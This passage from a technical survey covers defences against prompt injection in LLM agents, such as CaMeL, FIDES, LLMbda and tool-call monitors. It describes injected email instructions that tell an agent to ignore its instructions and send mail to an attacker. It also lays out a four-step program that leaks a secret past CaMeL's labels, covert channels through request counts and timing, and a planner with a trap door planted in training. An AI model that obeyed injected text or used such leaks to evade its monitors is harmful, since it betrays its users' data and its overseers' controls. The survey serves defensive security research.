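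*AI Data Security*, which the NSA issued with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies in May 2025, comes closer to a rule about labels. It advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. It also recommends digital signatures and tamper-evident records of where data came from. These would help show which documents went into a model, but they would not prove what can come out of it. The defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 required the defence department to write an AI cybersecurity policy covering threats such as data leakage and tampering with models, but did not require formal proof.

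In October 2026 the Pentagon started a trial of AI in managing classification, including the labels themselves. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the memo that began the trial. According to the memo, outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. The complaint is an old one, and AI may well label documents more consistently than overworked staff. But adapters and clearance-checked retrieval both depend on documents being labeled correctly. If an AI system marks a Secret report Unclassified and nobody reviews the decision, every later check will let the report through, even if it works correctly.

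## Enforcing labels around an untrusted model: information-flow control for AI agents, 2023–2026

If documents carry correct labels, ordinary software can enforce those labels even on a program that nobody can verify. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read email, search files or send messages. The model only outputs requests to call the tools, and conventional code carries them out and can check each one first. In the Orange Book's terms, the model is an untrusted subject. *AgentKernel* (2026) therefore places the agent outside the trusted computing base (TCB) and treats it as something a kernel must contain.

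### Prompt injection as a Trojan horse

An agent's context is a single run of text that mixes the user's request with emails, web pages and files, and the model may follow an instruction that appears anywhere in it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker.

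This works like the Trojan horse that Daniel Edwards identified. The agent acts with its user's permissions, as the hostile text editor did, so a monitor that checks only permissions lets it send the email. The attack is easier now because nobody has to install a hostile program. An agent that was working as intended can start following the attacker's instructions as soon as malicious text enters its context.

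*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers stopped SQL injection by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text. English has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the same solution does not work inside a model. Training a model to ignore injected instructions helps, but does not guarantee that it will. The paper cites a study in which attackers who knew how each defence worked beat most of twelve published defences more than 90 percent of the time. It also cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with a hundred.

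Writing the security rule into the model's instructions has the same weakness. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the rule then reaches the model in the same input as the text it should control.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping hostile text away from the model that chooses the actions. A privileged model receives the user's request and calls the tools, but never receives outside text. A separate quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. Its answers go into variables, and the privileged model handles only the variables' names.

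In Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues identified a gap in Willison's scheme and described CaMeL, a system to close it. Under the scheme, an attacker cannot change which tools the agent calls but can change the data it passes to them. If the quarantined model looks for Bob's address in a hostile email, it may return the attacker's address, and the agent will send the attacker the document meant for Bob.

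CaMeL therefore labels every value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model, which has seen only the request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
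2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. When it fetches the email, it attaches a label recording where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. Because the address derives from the email, the interpreter gives it the email's label.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool, a small Python function that inspects the labels of the tool's inputs. If the address is not one the user already trusts, the interpreter asks the user for approval.

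The hostile email can still change the address, but the wrong address carries a label that stops the program at step 4.

### FIDES: labels that combine

CaMeL fixes its whole plan before reading any outside text. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses its actions one at a time and can react to what it finds. Each FIDES label has two parts. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, much like the trust labels that Jelen wanted for Class A2. The other lists the people who may read the data. A value derived from data labelled (i₁, R₁) and (i₂, R₂) gets the label

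(untrusted if i₁ or i₂ is untrusted, otherwise trusted; R₁ ∩ R₂)

Nobody can tell which parts of a context influenced a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in the context. Once the context included one outside email, every later action would count as untrusted, much as file labels kept rising under ADEPT-50. To prevent this, when a result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows only the variable's name to the planner, the model that chooses the actions. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model process it, or read it and accept the higher label.

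The check comes immediately before each tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, who include most of the FIDES team, describe two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the agent chose the call in a trusted context, and the inputs that matter, such as the recipient's address, are trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data may already read it.

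A tool that changes something important, such as a bank payment, must satisfy the first rule. A tool that sends data out must satisfy at least one of the two rules.

### One email task, step by step

Suppose Dana asks the agent to summarise three emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Omar, whose address she supplies. The third email comes from an attacker and contains the hidden instruction. FIDES works out each email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients.

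| Value or proposed action | Integrity | Permitted readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Trusted | Anyone | Goes to the planner |
| Email 1, from Priya to Dana and Omar | Untrusted | Dana, Omar, Priya | Goes into a variable |
| Email 2, from Omar to Dana | Untrusted | Dana, Omar | Goes into a variable |
| Email 3, from the attacker to Dana | Untrusted | Dana, the attacker | Goes into a variable |
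| Summary by the quarantined model | Untrusted | Dana | Goes into a variable |
| Send the summary to Omar | Trusted choice and address | Dana | Allowed as a trusted action |

The planner never reads the attacker's instruction, so it has no reason to follow it. Now suppose the planner reads the three emails itself:

| Value or proposed action | Integrity | Permitted readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
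| The planner's context | Untrusted | Dana | Every later choice is untrusted |
| Send email 1 to the attacker | Untrusted choice and address | Dana, Omar, Priya | Blocked under both rules |
| Send the summary to Omar | Untrusted choice | Dana | Blocked under both rules |

In the first run, Omar receives a summary that draws on an email he was not entitled to read. FIDES allows this declassification because Dana asked for it before any outside text could influence the agent. In the second run, FIDES stops both the theft and Dana's own task. Without the attacker's email, the readers of the summary would have been Dana and Omar, and the permitted-flow rule would have let it through. An outsider can therefore block such a task by sending Dana an email.

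The attacker can also interfere with the successful run. Email 3 might contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary, which the planner would then send. Dana's organisation could require the text of a message to be trusted too, but then no agent could forward a summary of outside mail.

### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that their label checks can enforce explicit secrecy, which prevents an agent's tool calls from copying a secret into a public place. Formally, let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that agree on everything public, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls the agent makes when it starts from d₁. Then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also agree on everything public.

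The property applies the same calls to both versions, so an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent chose. Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues thought it too strict because it would essentially forbid an agent to write anything public once it had read anything secret.

### Security, tasks completed and cost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings and a set of prompt injections. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent without label checks, and never against that agent or FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

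| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75 | 70 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37 | 73 | 37.5 | 20 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59 | 41 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Storing results in variables restores much of the task completion lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Newer models may do better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids, such as paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file.

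CaMeL's reported results were better. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77 percent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It processed about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent, counting both input and output. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, later tested CaMeL on the banking tasks and found that it completed 67 to 71 percent with its policies off and only 37.5 percent with them on. The reduction in completed tasks therefore depends heavily on the tasks and on how strict the policies are.

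The security scores have a weakness too, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance, and the defences that failed against the adaptive attackers had also scored well on fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of privileges. Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but the test used one small model and one hand-written attack.

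### A leak in CaMeL and a proof that excludes it

An agent can reveal a secret through its decisions. For example, a program might email the attacker only if the user's bank balance is above some threshold. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL has a strict mode for such cases, in which anything that depends on a condition inherits the condition's label. The email then counts as derived from the balance, and the interpreter blocks it.

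Garby and colleagues found a way around this, using a trick known since the 1970s. The program works in four steps:

1. It creates two public variables, rich and tmp, and sets both to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, it sets tmp to false.
3. If tmp is true, it sets rich to false.
4. If rich is true, it emails the attacker.

When the balance is high, step 2 changes tmp, and the interpreter labels tmp secret. Step 3 then does nothing, so rich stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, step 2 does nothing, step 3 sets rich to false, and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is high, although rich has a public label in both runs. A planner working as intended would not write such a program, so the leak matters most if someone has subverted the planner.

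LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, prevents this by stopping any program that tries to change public state under a secret condition, though the stop itself can reveal one bit. In CaMeL, the loop that retries failed programs runs in ordinary Python without labels, so an attacker could also use repeated failures to extract a secret one bit at a time. LLMbda runs its retry loop inside the labelled language.

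Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. This means that changing the secret inputs cannot change the probabilities of the public results, except by changing whether the program finishes. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, and the theorem covers the same interpreter that calls the model. It does not cover timing.

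LLMbda programs can also endorse a value, relabelling it from untrusted to trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement never exposes secrets. With endorsement, the team's agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, and attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file that the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, the interpreter blocks this attack but also blocks payment of a genuine bill from the same source.

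About two thirds of the attacks in this test needed tool calls that the agent's plan would never contain, so they would have failed even without labels. Because just 47 combinations of task and attack remain, even a perfect score on them gives 95 percent confidence only that the agent resists at least 92.4 percent of such attacks.

### Security relative to an honest agent

Noninterference forbids some disclosures that users intend. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Instead of requiring noninterference, the paper compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can distinguish two versions of the user's data only when the imaginary agent would also let them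 do so. An injected request for the calendar is therefore harmless under this definition, because a genuine request would have had the same result. The definition is violated if an injection makes the agent send the user's password reset code as well.

Dongol proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that a simple monitor can achieve this. The monitor must permanently remove every tool that an injection could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. If it waits until the agent has read a secret, an injected call can run before the tools are removed. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and that when the model obeys an injection does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. It also covers only agents that fix their plan before reading outside text.

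However, an agent that has lost its email tool cannot answer the email it just read. A monitor that refused every call would also pass the test, so designers must check separately that the agent is still useful. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the comparison to the integrity of data under prompt injection.

### The reference monitor's three requirements

CaMeL and FIDES check every tool call that passes through their own code, so a call that takes another route goes unchecked. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists the absence of such routes among the assumptions that each installation has to make true. Agents that use a command line are harder to cover because an innocent-looking command can do many things. *Tether* (2026) addresses this by tracing the requests a command makes to the operating system and the network, and inferring from them whether it is reading,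 copying or uploading a file.

Running the check outside the model prevents an attacker's wording from affecting it, but the checking code still needs protection from other software. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that inspects everything entering and leaving an agent's isolated environment, assumes this protection is in place. A verified kernel such as seL4 could provide much of it.

These designs differ most from the language model in the mail guard on the third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to analyse, because their model's billions of weights stay outside the TCB. The TCB is still larger than a label comparison, since it includes the interpreter, the tools and the code that assigns labels. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted untrusted text into a longer string, the text became trusted. *Agenra* (2026) checks tool calls with a core whose functions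 have Lean proofs, but it still relies on an unproved compiler and on the code that passes each approved call to its tool.

FIDES treats its planner as partly trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the planner is honest as long as its context is clean, and the trusted-action rule depends on this assumption. If an attacker had planted a trap door in the planner during training, the planner could choose to send a secret anywhere, and FIDES would accept the choice as trusted. A system for classified data would therefore have to apply the permitted-flow rule to every message and leave exceptions to a trusted subject, as Bell and LaPadula did. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, adopts the Bell–LaPadula model as its main rule. LLMbda offers comparable protection against a subverted model, provided that the plan contains no endorsements and the tools check their inputs'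 labels.

### Influence without copying

Tracking copied text is not enough to protect an agent. *PerMIT* (unrelated to *Permit*), a 2026 design for protecting agents' long-term memory, describes an attacker who plants either "invoice overdue" or "already settled" in a document. The agent pays in the first case but not the second, yet the payment order contains none of the planted words. A system that tracks only copied data would miss the attacker's influence in both cases. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) therefore defines a value as tainted if outside text helped cause it.

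FIDES catches this case when the planner reads the document, because the whole context then becomes untrusted. It also lets designers relax the rule. To find out whether an email contains a meeting request, for example, the planner can query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, which the policy can accept as safe enough to act on. Costa and colleagues argue that one bit is too small to carry an instruction. That is right for a single answer, but an attacker who controls many answers controls many bits. Garby and colleagues add that nobody can tell from a particular run whether such an exception was harmless or a leak.

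Covert channels also remain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a program that requests a web page as many times as the value of a secret number, so the website's operator can learn the number by counting the requests. CaMeL's strict mode deals with channels that pass through the program's own decisions, and CaMeL programs have no access to a clock, but an outsider can still time the agent's messages. Costa and colleagues leave timing out of their model.

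### Who approves the exceptions

When the list of permitted readers becomes too short for the task, a person must approve an exception. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that these requests cause fatigue, and Willison fears that people will end up approving every request. The Standard Mail Guard depended on its users in the same way.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that agents without labels already ask people to approve important actions, so a fair comparison should count those approvals too. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and rules, so that it can avoid plans that break them, and by letting users endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse it once to allow all ten calls. On AgentDojo this reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. However, a user who endorses a hostile email gives the attacker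 all ten actions, whereas approving a single call would have allowed only one.

Prudentia has no equivalent for secrecy. Kolluri and colleagues decided that the choice to release private data depends too much on the situation to be made once for all calls, so the user must approve each one.

How much an approval covers also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email. If her approval covers the next message of any kind, an injected call can use it first and send her private data. An approval limited to the exact text she saw would let the injected call send only that text. The monitor in *APPA* (2026) also limits each exception to one exact call. It logs the exception and leaves all labels unchanged, so later calls gain no authority from it.

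### Who writes the policies

All these systems enforce rules and labels that someone has to supply. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. Nobody can do this for attacks that have not happened yet. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the version of FIDES offered for general use, data counts as trusted if someone forgets to label it. The Orange Book was safer because it required an authorised user to supply the missing label.

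Labels must also stay attached to data when it moves between systems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL so that values keep their labels when one agent passes them to another, as the Orange Book required for exported files.

Software can find some mistakes in a plan before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates a CaMeL program into a diagram of its possible steps and checks it against rules about the whole task, such as that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation and the model tries again. This keeps a long task from failing at its last step, but a person still has to think of the rules.

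Dongol's approach needs no written policy on what an agent may release, because it uses the plan as the standard. But it assumes the plan is correct. If the planner misreads the request and arranges to send Alice's calendar to the wrong person, the imaginary honest agent sends it there too, so the real agent counts as secure when it does the same.
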